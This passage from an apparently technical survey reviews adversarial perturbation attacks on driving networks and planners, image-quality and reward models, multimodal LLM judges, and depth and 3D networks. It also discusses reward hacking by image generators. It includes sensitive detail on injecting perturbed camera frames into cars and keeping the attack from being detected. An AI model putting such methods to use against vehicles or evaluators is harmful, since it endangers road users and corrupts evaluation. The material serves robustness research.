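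The ratio at the smallest budget is also puzzling. Even allowing for rounding in the noise figure of 0.0002, the ratio is at least 580, which is higher than any linear function could produce. Either the slope increased at first along the attack's path, or the two averages came from different sets of frames.

### One perturbation for a whole drive

The shared perturbation in the table stopped improving at a budget of about 2. Wu and colleagues explain that a larger perturbation raises the output for some images but lowers it for others. Their algorithm may also contribute, because it goes through a recorded drive and adjusts the perturbation only for images where the output has the wrong sign, for example where the car still steers left when the attacker wants it to go right.

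Zhang and colleagues got much larger shifts with a perturbation tuned to each recording. They tested three networks on 14 recordings of city driving, some real and some simulated. The average steering error was 29.2 degrees on one network, 25.6 on another and 3.5 on the third, MotionTransformer. Speed errors averaged between 11 and 22 km/h. The attack would be harder if the perturbation had to be prepared before the drive, because the recording would not include the street ahead.

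### Fog and painted lines

Other researchers have made visible changes to the scene. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* describes a network trained to add fog to sunny road photos so that the steering output changes. The fog moved the output of two steering networks by an average of 1.8 to 1.9 radians, or more than 100 degrees. The structural similarity between the clear and foggy photos was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

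The argument for calling this an attack is that a person would steer the same way in both photos. That is reasonable for light fog, but thick fog also hides part of the road, so some of the error may come from missing information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of changes that people can't see.

Retraining worked far better here than in Deng and colleagues' tests. After training on foggy photos, the average shifts fell to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. The training fog and the test fog both came from the proposed fog-making method, so the networks had to learn to ignore only one fairly narrow kind of change. A pixel-level attacker can choose among a vast number of directions and calculate a new one after retraining.

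*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) used a driving simulator to test simple physical changes, such as lines painted on the road. It criticized most earlier demonstrations for studying perception separately from control of the car.

### From single frames to driving

Most of these experiments are open-loop tests, in which researchers perturb recorded frames one at a time and the network's output does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a real or simulated car, so each error changes the next camera frame.

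A small, steady steering error could put a car in the next lane, while a much larger error that switches between left and right from frame to frame might hardly move it sideways. Suppose an attack turns the front wheels by one extra degree on a car that is travelling at 15 metres per second and has axles 2.7 metres apart. If nothing corrects the error, the car drifts sideways by about 0.7 metres in the first second and 2.9 metres in the first two, because the drift grows with the square of the time. Most success thresholds would not count a one-degree error as a successful attack.

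Feedback can also help the car, because the network normally steers back when the lane shifts to one side of the image, so an isolated error may correct itself. An attacker who perturbs every frame can prevent this by pushing each output in the same direction. In Wu and colleagues' simulator tests, the image-specific attack sent the car off the road within several seconds at a budget of 1, while random noise of the same size had little effect. The shared perturbation was weaker but made the car hard to control at sharp corners, which require large steering angles.

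Wu and colleagues also trained networks for a second simulator and a small wheeled robot, and found both vulnerable. However, all of these networks steer from a single camera and have no other sensor that could reveal the error.

### Closed-loop tests of current systems

Newer driving systems often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator, changing only the camera images. One of its attacks adds faint ghost objects within a limit of 4 or 8, presumably in brightness steps. This attack doesn't use the driving system's gradients, so it is a weaker kind of attack than those above.

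CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. With ghost objects in every frame at a budget of 8, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 5.4, even though its lidar was intact. It still finished the route, so the whole drop came from collisions and traffic violations. Its average distance from the lane centre was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.23 without the attack, so a test that measured only steering would not have detected the drop.

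Interfuser's score fell less, from 74 to 50, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that limits what the car may do. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

The detailed scores are too noisy to rank the attacks. At a budget of 4, Transfuser scored 23 with ghost objects in every frame, 1 with them in every fourth frame, and 60 with them in every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 under some simulated electromagnetic interference, higher than its score without interference. All runs used the same 1,130-metre route, and hitting one vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a few chance events can decide the result.

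*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a milder effect on LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive. Perturbing the camera images at every 50th frame lowered the driving score by 19% on average, compared with 7% for other attack methods. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which corrupts text inputs instead of images, found that a deviation can sometimes hide one failure while causing another. For example, a car that was about to hit something might swerve off the road instead. The size of an output shift therefore doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

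### Planners that choose from a list

Many systems now score a fixed list of possible paths and follow the one with the highest score, rather than calculating a steering angle directly. These systems have decision boundaries, which regression networks lack, so a small change in the scores can make the car switch to a completely different path.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that score candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. They used an iterated gradient attack with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and changed only the front camera's image. Choosing the highest score has no useful gradient, so they replaced that step with a score-weighted average of all the paths. The attack's objective rewards paths that rush forward, leave the lane or brake suddenly.

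| Planner | Collisions without attack | Attack on the training error | Attack on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

Both attacks had the same budget, so the gap between the last two columns comes from their different objectives. Raising the planner's training error makes its output worse overall but doesn't necessarily cause a crash. On GTRS-Dense, this attack hardly changed the collision rate.

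In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was 30% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 51% at 8/255 and 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255. The rate may have levelled off because a planner that chooses from a fixed list of paths can do no worse than the most dangerous one, whereas a linear output would keep shifting as the budget grew.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested the planners on NAVSIM, which checks each planned path against recorded traffic rather than running a full closed loop. The other vehicles don't react to the car. The planner also gets no new images along the altered path, so it has no chance to recover.

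### Access to the camera feed

All the pixel-level attacks assume that someone can alter the image between the camera and the neural network. Chernikova and colleagues explain that a car's electronic control units exchange messages over a shared CAN bus, which doesn't check who sent them, so an attacker who has taken over one unit could send false camera images. Deng and colleagues assume that malware enters through a wireless software update.

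An attacker with that much access might be able to interfere with the steering directly, so the reason to alter images instead is that neither the car nor its driver would notice a subtle perturbation. Deng and colleagues argue that the car or its driver could detect direct interference, and that a driver would notice if the camera display showed a different scene.

The attacker must also compute perturbations as fast as the camera supplies frames. Wu and colleagues' sign step ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with smoother perturbations that are harder to see, but each frame took about 6.7 seconds to prepare. In open-loop tests, the attack caused a simulated safety violation in 87% of daytime scenes for SimLingo, a driving system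 based on a language model.

Calculating gradients inside the car can also reveal the attack. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the sign and optimisation attacks raised GPU memory use by about 50% on the Epoch network and by 10% to 18% on the other two. Adding a perturbation computed in advance raised it by about 2% at most, so monitoring the car's hardware would probably not detect it.

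## Experiments on image-quality networks

An image-quality network predicts the average rating that people would give an image. To train one, researchers collect human ratings for many photos and fit the network to the averages. Most networks in the experiments below are no-reference networks, which score a photo without comparing it to a clean original.

Image-quality networks are well suited to studying small perturbations because human perception defines the correct output. If people see no difference between a photo and its perturbed copy, the network should give both the same score. A higher score is still an error if people notice the noise, since noise rarely improves a photo.

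### Underwater photos

Underwater photos lose red light and contrast, and many programs try to restore them. Researchers often use image-quality networks to decide which program did best. In a benchmark from November 2026, Singh and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a raw photo outscore a restored one. They took the first 50 scenes from each of three collections (UID2021, SAUD and SOTA) and applied ten gradient steps to each raw photo to raise its score. The table shows the share of scenes in which the raw photo scored higher than the restored version that people had rated best.

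| Network | UID2021, before | SAUD, before | SOTA, before | All scenes, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | 28% | 22% | 50% | 100% |
| LIQE | 8% | 2% | 16% | 100% |
| TOPIQ-NR | 54% | 32% | 50% | 100% |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 66% | 42% | 64% | 100% |
| RALI | 40% | 20% | 44% | 100% |

The results at 8/255 were also 100% throughout, so the experiment can't show which network is the most robust or how small a budget would have been enough.

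Singh and colleagues counted wins but did not report how many points the scores moved. In some scenes a small shift may have been enough to decide a win, because the networks' choices between versions of a photo are fragile even without an attack. Flipping both photos from left to right doesn't change their quality, but on UID2021 it reversed 10% of MUSIQ's choices and 7% of RALI's. Halving the size of both photos reversed 30% and 38%, respectively.

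The networks' agreement with people was also weak before the attacks. Singh and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The five networks scored between 0.02 and 0.56 on the three collections. An attack on such a network often doesn't have to overcome a large difference in scores. But LIQE had scored the raw photo above the best enhancement in only one of the 50 SAUD scenes, and the attack reversed its ranking in the other 49.

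Unlike the attack, random noise made the raw photos less likely to win, even though the noise was several times larger. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, to the raw photos. For all five networks, the noisy photo beat the best enhancement in at most 10% of the scenes in any collection.

Random noise would raise a linear network's score about as often as it lowered it, so the consistent fall in score can't be a first-order effect. The fall suggests that these networks detect grain and score it lower, as people do. The attack also adds fine grain, but the signs of its changes follow the input gradient, and the resulting gain in score outweighs any penalty for the grain.

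### Penalising the input gradient

The best source on the size of the score changes is the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who attacked four other quality networks. They trained on 80% of LIVEC, a collection of photos that people rated online, and tested on the rest. They trained each network twice, once normally and once with a penalty on the L1 norm of its input gradient.

Under the linear account, a smaller norm should lead to a smaller output shift for an L∞ budget. To test this, Liu and colleagues attacked both versions with a single gradient-sign step of ε = 0.005, lowering scores above 50 and raising the others. Each cell of the table gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The last two columns are rank correlations.

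| Network | Root-mean-square score change | Scores before and after attack | Scores and human ratings, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 19.2 → 7.9 | 0.043 → 0.941 | 0.899 → 0.859 |
| MANIQA | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.428 → 0.878 | 0.876 → 0.871 |
| DBCNN | 32.8 → 19.1 | −0.333 → 0.227 | 0.866 → 0.856 |
| LinearityIQA | 48.1 → 37.0 | −0.429 → −0.426 | 0.832 → 0.820 |

The penalty reduced the score change on every network. On HyperIQA, the attack had destroyed almost all of the original ranking of the photos, but the penalty kept the ranking nearly intact. Liu and colleagues also confirmed that the penalty reduced the gradient norms on all four networks. They compared the distributions of the norms without giving averages, so it is unclear whether the score changes shrank in proportion to the norms.

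Liu and colleagues estimated the norm during training with a gradient-sign step of 0.01, which is the same kind of step the attack uses but twice as large. A network could therefore become flat along that step while remaining steep in other directions. They also ran an iterated attack, which is a better check for this, on HyperIQA at several strengths. The penalised version's scores always changed less than the original's.

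### Why LinearityIQA barely improved

On LinearityIQA, the penalty cut the score change by 23%, compared with 59% on HyperIQA, but left the rank correlation almost unchanged. The attack lowers high scores and raises low ones, which helps explain this result. For example, two photos with scores of 60 and 40 swap ranks once each score has moved by more than 10 points.

When the shifts are large enough, every photo that started above 50 ends up below every photo that started below 50. If all the scores move by the same amount, the photos within each group keep their order, so larger shifts don't change the ranking any further. If the two groups are equally large, the rank correlation is then about −0.5. LinearityIQA was already close to this value at −0.429. A shift of 37 points was apparently still enough to swap most of the photos, so the rank correlation did not reflect the improvement.

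The penalty's weight may also have affected the results. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.0005 for LinearityIQA and DBCNN, 0.001 for HyperIQA and 0.003 for MANIQA. The two networks with the smallest weight improved least. The weights aren't strictly comparable, since the networks have different training objectives and MANIQA's raw scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. But when Liu and colleagues varied the weight, larger weights generally led to smaller score changes, so a stronger penalty might have protected LinearityIQA better.

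A stronger penalty would also have made the network less accurate. In the main experiment, HyperIQA lost the most accuracy, with its root-mean-square error against human ratings rising from 9.9 to 12.6 points on unattacked photos. Reducing the gradient-estimation step from 0.01 to 0.001 protected DBCNN much better but lowered its correlation with human ratings from 0.856 to 0.788. A quality network needs to respond to blur and grain, so some of the sensitivity that the penalty removes is probably useful. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues have since compared 30 defences on nine quality networks in *Guardians of Image Quality*.

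### Gradient norms and score changes

Liu and colleagues also plotted the average gradient norm of each network against its score change under attack. Networks with smaller norms tended to have smaller changes and to keep more of their original ranking.

The plot supports the linear formula only indirectly. The score changes came from a single perturbation that the researchers had computed on a different network and added to every photo. Its signs did not follow the gradients of the tested networks, so it could produce only a fraction of the shift that the formula predicts. The plot would match the formula closely only if this fraction were similar for all the networks.

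MANIQA's scores shifted least under both the shared perturbation and the gradient-sign step, followed by those of HyperIQA, DBCNN and LinearityIQA. A large gradient would make a network's scores shift further under both. A direct test would compare the predicted and measured shifts for each photo, using that photo's own gradient-sign perturbation.

### How the choice of attack changed the results

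Liu and colleagues found that the effect of the gradient-sign step depended heavily on its objective. On DBCNN, an attack that directly raised or lowered the score changed it by 32.8 points. Maximising the squared difference from the original score changed it by 14.6 points, and maximising the absolute difference changed it by 13.1. They called the reason an interesting question for research.

The zero-gradient trap is a likely explanation, since both differences are zero at the original photo. But if it had affected every photo, none of the scores would have changed. Tiny numerical differences between two runs of the network may have produced a nonzero gradient for some photos. The scores would then change a lot for those photos and not at all for the rest.

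The study also tested the Perceptual Attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the score while keeping the photo similar to the original. The results differed enormously between networks:

- On LinearityIQA, the root-mean-square change was 115.7 points, more than the full width of the rating scale. This is possible because nothing in such a network has to keep its output between 0 and 100.
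- On DBCNN, it was 64.0 points, and the penalty reduced it to 14.5.
- On MANIQA, it was less than 0.1 points, and the ranking of the photos did not change.

The last result reflects a failure of the Perceptual Attack rather than near-perfect robustness in MANIQA, since the gradient-sign step moved the same network's score by 15.5 points. The attack may have failed because Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every network. It weighs the change in score against the change in the photo's appearance, and because MANIQA's raw scores run from 0 to 1, a change in its score may have counted for too little.

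With the penalty, the Perceptual Attack moved HyperIQA's scores by only 0.13 points, but the gradient-sign step still moved them by 7.9. Here too, the larger figure better indicates how far an attacker could move the scores.

### Whether people would rate the attacked photos differently

These results count as errors only if people would rate the original and the attacked photo about equally. Singh et al. and Liu et al. both relied on numerical measures of similarity and did not show attacked photos to raters.

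Liu and colleagues chose their attack settings so that most attacked photos had a structural similarity above 0.9. This is weak evidence that the changes were hard to see, since Sen and colleagues found that structural similarity did not match what their viewers noticed. The size of the changes is stronger evidence, because a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps, and the median viewer in Sen and colleagues' experiment first noticed a gradient-sign pattern at about 4 steps.

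The signal-to-noise ratios that Singh and colleagues report correspond to a root-mean-square change of between 1.1 and 1.5 brightness steps per colour value at a budget of 2/255, depending on the network. At 8/255, the change is between 3.9 and 5.0 steps, close to the point where a careful viewer might see it.

A visible change doesn't always affect a rating, though. In a study by Singh and colleagues, 20 raters compared raw underwater photos with edited copies and picked the one with better overall quality. One edit was mild Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps. The noisy copy won 42% of the 160 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 55%. The raters may have slightly preferred the clean photos, but the difference was too small to be sure.

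The attack at 8/255 changed the photos by about as much as this noise, and the attack at 2/255 by less than a third as much. If people react to the attack's pattern as they do to random noise, the smaller attack should hardly affect their ratings. But an attack pattern can have more visible structure than random noise, and the raters used their own screens, which may have hidden fine grain. The raters did penalise strong noise. When it reached about 26 brightness steps, the noisy copy won only 9% of the votes.

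Other attacks are designed to hide the perturbation. As *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes, Jari Korhonen and Junyong You used a Sobel filter, which detects edges, to place the changes in textured parts of the photo, such as grass or gravel, where grain is harder to see than in a clear sky. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) introduced the Perceptual Attack that Liu and colleagues later used. The paper tested four measures for limiting the visible difference: the L∞ norm, structural similarity, and two based on trained networks.

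### Scorers that train image generators

Developers of image generators also use reward models, which are networks that take an image and its text prompt and output a score predicting how much people would like the image. Developers train the generator to produce images with higher scores. Anyone who can raise the score without improving the image can mislead this training or gain a better place on a public ranking of generators.

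Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, attacked language models that accept images and act as judges. Only some of these judges resemble regression networks. One that does is VQAScore, whose score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. This probability varies continuously with the pixels, so an attacker can follow its gradient. Other judges write out a rating as text or combine the answers to many short questions.

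Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the image but not the judge's instructions. They found that attacks adapted from earlier work could raise the scores of every kind of judge they tested, although often by a limited amount. Their own attack aims both to raise the probability that the model answers "Yes" to simple questions about the image and to move the model's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. This made the perturbation work better across judges with different scoring methods.

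An earlier target was CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP network to measure how well an image matches a text. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports an average increase of 27.3% in this score after optimising the images. The increase depended heavily on colour. Converting the optimised images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with only 8.5% for the original images. The study used this difference to detect manipulated images with up to 91% accuracy.

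A possible explanation is that the attack's changes to different colours partly cancel when greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average. This would happen if, for example, the attack raised the red value and lowered the green one. However, the conversion lowered the score by more than the attack had raised it, so it must have done more than undo the attack.

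*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a different attack that perturbs the images used to train the reward model. The perturbations had a clear effect once the budget exceeded 8/255. Because this attack changes what the model learns, its success is weak evidence about the input gradient of a model trained on clean data.

### Reward hacking as an attack by the generator

A reward model's errors can also be exploited without an attacker. Some training methods calculate the reward model's input gradient, the same vector an attacker would use, and pass it back through the generated image to the generator's weights. Training can therefore steer the generator towards images that exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal in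 a way that worsens performance on the goal itself.

Reward hacking differs from the attacks above mainly because it has no perturbation budget. The generator can change the whole picture, and the damage is often easy to see. Reward hacking is therefore not evidence that invisible changes can move the score, though a steep input gradient could contribute to both problems.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested this connection. They defined the sharpness of a reward model r as the average fall in reward when each image x moves a short distance ρ against the gradient:

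r(x) − r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖₂).

By the linear approximation, this is about ρ‖∇r(x)‖₂, so sharpness is essentially the L2 norm of the input gradient.

Kim and Sim trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximise the score of the reward model HPSv2. During training, they tracked HPSv2's sharpness on the generated images and scored those images with two other reward models as a substitute for human judgement. Sharpness was negatively correlated with both scores, at −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Since sharpness and image quality can both drift during training, these correlations don't show that one caused the other.

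Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the training. They maximised the reward after the short step against the gradient, instead of the reward at the generated image. For a small step, this is nearly the same as maximising r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖₂. The gradient term resembles the penalty that Liu and colleagues used, but here the reward model stays fixed and the generator learns to avoid images where the reward is steep. Kim and Sim combined this objective with a similar perturbation of the generator's weights.

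The table shows the results for one training method, AlignProp, on a standard set of prompts.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with both perturbations | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised the HPSv2 score it was optimising but lowered PickScore, a sign of mild reward hacking. Training with the perturbations raised all three scores. Kim and Sim report that perturbing only the images or only the weights also helped, so a flatter reward accounts for part of the gain but not necessarily all of it. The two other reward models may share some of HPSv2's weaknesses, and Kim and Sim acknowledge that their test with 17 human raters was too small to settle whether people agreed with the scores.

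## Networks that output depth maps and images

A depth network that takes a photo of 640 by 192 pixels outputs 122,880 distances. A small perturbation δ changes the depth map by about Jδ, where each row of the Jacobian J is the input gradient of one distance. The attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the outputs, even though raising a pixel value may increase some distances and reduce others.

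### The most sensitive direction

The singular value decomposition of J gives the best perturbation under an L2 budget. It finds orthogonal input directions v₁, v₂, …, called the right singular vectors, and orthogonal output directions u₁, u₂, … that match them. Moving the image a short distance t along vᵢ moves the output by about σᵢt along uᵢ, where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of J, from largest to smallest.

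If a perturbation has a component aᵢ along each vᵢ, the squared length of the output shift is Σσᵢ²aᵢ². The budget limits Σaᵢ², so the attacker does best to spend all of it on v₁:

δ = ±ε₂v₁, which gives ‖Jδ‖₂ = ε₂σ₁.

With a single output, v₁ points along the gradient and σ₁ is the gradient's length, so the formula matches the single-output result.

Balda and colleagues write the Jacobian of a layered network as a product, J = D_L W_L … D₁W₁, where each W holds the weights of one layer and each D holds the slopes of that layer's activation functions. ReLU slopes are 0 or 1, so in a ReLU network σ₁ can't exceed the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Ten layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 1.5 could together make a perturbation about 58 times larger, but only if the output of each layer lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

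The attacker can find v₁ without storing J. They start with a random direction v, compute u = Jv and then Jᵀu, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the component along v₁ soon dominates.

### Two outputs and two inputs

Suppose a network takes two inputs and outputs two distances, A and B. Raising the first input by one unit raises both distances by 3. Raising the second input by one unit raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. The table shows the effect of four perturbations.

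| Change to inputs | Change in A | Change in B | L2 length of output shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.042 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.014 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

The singular values are 4.24 and 1.41. With an L2 budget of 0.01, changing only the first input produces the largest shift in the output, 0.042. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, the attacker can change both inputs by the full amount, but raising the two distances requires opposite changes to the second input. A gradient-sign step can raise either A or B by 0.04, but no perturbation within the budget raises both by that much.

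### Why the L∞ problem is hard

When a network has several outputs, a best perturbation under an L∞ budget can still move every input value by the full ε, which leaves only the signs to choose. The squared shift in the outputs now contains a term for every pair of input values, so the best sign for one depends on the signs of the others.

If three inputs each shift a pair of outputs by the same distance but in directions 120 degrees apart, any two of them produce a larger combined shift when perturbed with opposite signs. At least two of the three must have the same sign, however, so this can't hold for every pair. The best choice of signs shifts the output by twice the effect of one input, compared with three times for three aligned inputs.

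An image has hundreds of thousands of such conflicts to resolve. Balda and colleagues relate the task to MaxCut, a hard problem about dividing the nodes of a network into two groups. A standard approximation takes time proportional to the sixth power of the number of inputs, which is far too slow for images, so they use a greedy method. It sorts the inputs by the size of their effect, then gives each one the sign that adds most to the shift so far. This is fast but may miss the best combination of signs.

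An attacker can also avoid the problem by maximising a single number, such as the average depth. That number has an ordinary gradient, so the sign step is again the best perturbation to first order.

### Autoencoders and colourisation

Balda and colleagues tested these methods on two autoencoders, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photos, and on a network that colours greyscale photos. They measured the damage by the output's signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over 20 images.

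In one example, the digit autoencoder removed random noise from the image but not an adversarial perturbation. This may be because it compresses each digit by 96%, which would reduce 784 numbers to about 31. Its Jacobian can therefore have at most about 31 nonzero singular values. Random noise spreads over all 784 input directions, so on average only 4% of its squared length falls within the 31 or so that affect the output. If the autoencoder reproduced those directions exactly and ignored the rest, random noise would shrink to about a fifth of its length, while a perturbation confined to those directions would pass through at full length.

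An autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input, so a perturbation that passes through at full size is not necessarily an error. Balda and colleagues found that the autoencoders were fairly robust. The colourisation network was much less stable, and nearly identical grey photos could produce clearly different colours. Recalculating the gradient over 20 steps lowered this network's output signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels compared with a single step, which means at least ten times the squared error. The linear approximation at the original photo therefore missed most of the damage an attacker could do. On the digit autoencoder, however, a single step based on the full Jacobian performed about as well as the iterated attacks.

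They also limited how many pixels the attacker could change. In a grey image, an L1 constraint leads to a single-pixel attack on the input with the longest column in J. A colour pixel has three values, so the algorithm finds the best signs for each pixel's three values and then picks the pixel with the largest effect. It repeats the process to attack more pixels. Changing one pixel hardly affected the CIFAR-10 autoencoder. Changing 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels did far more damage than random changes to 100 pixels. This is expected from the linear account when an output depends a little on many inputs.

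### Choosing a false depth map

An attacker can choose a whole false scene for a depth network to output. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked networks that estimate depth from a single photo. They picked a target depth map and took 500 gradient steps to reduce the relative difference between the network's output and the target, while capping the change to each pixel at a value between 0.002 and 0.02.

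Wong and colleagues first tried an attack from image segmentation, which pushes the output away from the original answer as well as towards the target. In a classifier, these two aims are compatible because lowering the probability of the old label raises the others. But a predicted distance can keep moving away from its original value without limit, so the attack overshot the target. They therefore kept only the part of the attack that moves the output towards the target.

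The main tests used Monodepth2, a network for road scenes, on 200 photos taken from a car. When the target was the original depth map made 10% nearer or farther, the remaining error was about 3% at a budget of 0.002 and below 0.5% at 0.02. Without an attack the error would be about 10%, so the attack achieved most of the change even at the smaller budget. That budget is half a brightness step, too fine for an 8-bit image file to store accurately. At 0.02, or about 5 steps, the attack could also make the scene appear 30% nearer or farther with little error.

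Other targets were harder to reach. Mirroring the depth map from left to right took a perturbation about twice as large as rescaling it by 10% did. Turning it upside down left an error of about 15% even with the largest perturbation allowed. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate the bottom of a photo with near objects, and they confirmed that it still predicted near objects there when the photo was upside down. A network for indoor scenes did not show this bias, and its depth maps were easier to turn upside down than to mirror.

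A target is easy to reach if it lies along output directions for which the Jacobian has large singular values. For Monodepth2, rescaling the whole scene seems to lie along such directions, while putting the road at the top does not seem to. This explanation is rough because 500 steps can take the image well beyond the region where one Jacobian applies.

Changing one kind of object without changing the rest of the scene was also harder. For a 10% change, the remaining error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but 6% for people and traffic signs, so the attack achieved less than half of the intended change for people and signs. Wong and colleagues could also make a cyclist or pedestrian disappear from the depth map. Perturbing only the surrounding pixels still removed parts of the person. Each predicted distance therefore depends on pixels far from the object, which gives the attacker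 many more inputs to use.

### Tests on newer depth models

Many newer depth systems add a small output network to a large, general-purpose image network, often DINOv2, which comes in several sizes. The table shows attacks on three of those sizes, using NYU Depth, a collection of indoor photos. Errors are root-mean-square, presumably in metres.

| DINOv2 size | Budget | Steps | Error without attack | Error under attack |
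|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3/255 | 50 | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Base | 8/255 | 10 | 0.396 | 0.645 |
| Large | 8/255 | 10 | 0.373 | 0.588 |

The result for the small network comes from Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*. An error of more than 6 metres is enormous for a room. The other two results, for larger networks, come from *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, where a larger perturbation budget did far less damage. The larger networks may be more robust, but the attack on them also used only a fifth as many steps and may have had a weaker objective. These results are therefore poor evidence of robustness until someone runs the stronger attack on the larger networks.

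The averages also don't show how uneven the damage was. On the base network, the ordinary error rose by 63%, but an error measure that squares each mistake and gives more weight to nearby surfaces rose more than sixfold. A few large mistakes on nearby surfaces could explain the difference.

Ordinary changes to the photo had little effect on the small network. Belousov and colleagues found that the error stayed between 0.56 and 0.65 after mirroring, blurring, compressing or removing colour. Their follow-up, *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), applied similar changes to attacked photos. Mirroring an attacked photo cut the error from 6.41 to 2.12, and blurring it cut the error to 0.74. This fits the linear account, because mirroring moves the attack's changes to positions where their signs no longer match the gradient, and blurring averages neighbouring changes with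 opposite signs.

Blurring is much less certain to help if the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can include the blur when calculating the gradient. Belousov and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to their defence, which rounds colours to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. They report that the defence still worked. However, rounding has no useful gradient, so these attackers had to use an approximation, and a better approximation might defeat the defence.

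### One step and many steps in stereo vision

A stereo network compares photos from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between the photos, which gives the point's distance. The *Stochastic Resonance* study attacked one such network, PSMNet, with a single gradient-sign step and with an iterated attack. The table gives the mean absolute error, presumably in pixels of shift.

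| Budget | One step | Iterated attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.01 | 6.83 | 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 5.05 | 63.97 | 12.7 |
| 0.01 | 8.49 | 131.66 | 15.5 |
| 0.02 | 14.83 | 161.70 | 10.9 |

The iterated attack did more than twice as much damage as the other attack at half a brightness step and over 12 times as much at 1.3 steps. They would have done equal damage if the network were linear and both attacks maximised the same single number. The error caused by the iterated attack grew ninefold when the budget grew 2.5-fold, so the network must have become much more sensitive along the attack's path. The attacker could use the gradient at the original photos to choose a starting direction, but estimates of the possible damage based on that gradient would be much too low. The error grew more slowly at larger budgets, probably because the network can output only a limited range of shifts.

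### Attacks on whole 3D scenes

Some recent networks reconstruct a complete scene from one or more photos. One of them, VGGT, outputs a cloud of 3D points, a depth map for each photo and the positions of the cameras. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT by training a second network to produce perturbations that pull all the points towards a single location.

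With eight photos of an object, the average distance between the original and attacked point clouds was 2.01. An ordinary iterated attack with 20 steps reached 1.96, and random noise reached 0.67. The threefold difference between the attack and noise understates how much more effective the attack is, because the distance can't grow much further once all the points have collapsed together. The attack targeted only the points, but the depth maps and camera positions also became much worse because all three outputs rely on the same internal layers.

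The perturbations in Song and colleagues' study have a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 brightness steps. Song and colleagues describe them as imperceptible, but the median viewer in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed a gradient-sign pattern at half that size.

*AdvSplat* (2026) tested networks that turn a few photos into a 3D scene and then draw it from a new viewpoint. A white-box attack on one of them, DepthSplat, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the drawn images from 21.1 to 6.8 decibels. The typical error per colour value therefore rose from about 9% to 46% of the brightness range. For networks that also estimate the camera positions, part of such an error can come from a shift in the scene's coordinates, which makes the network draw the wrong view.

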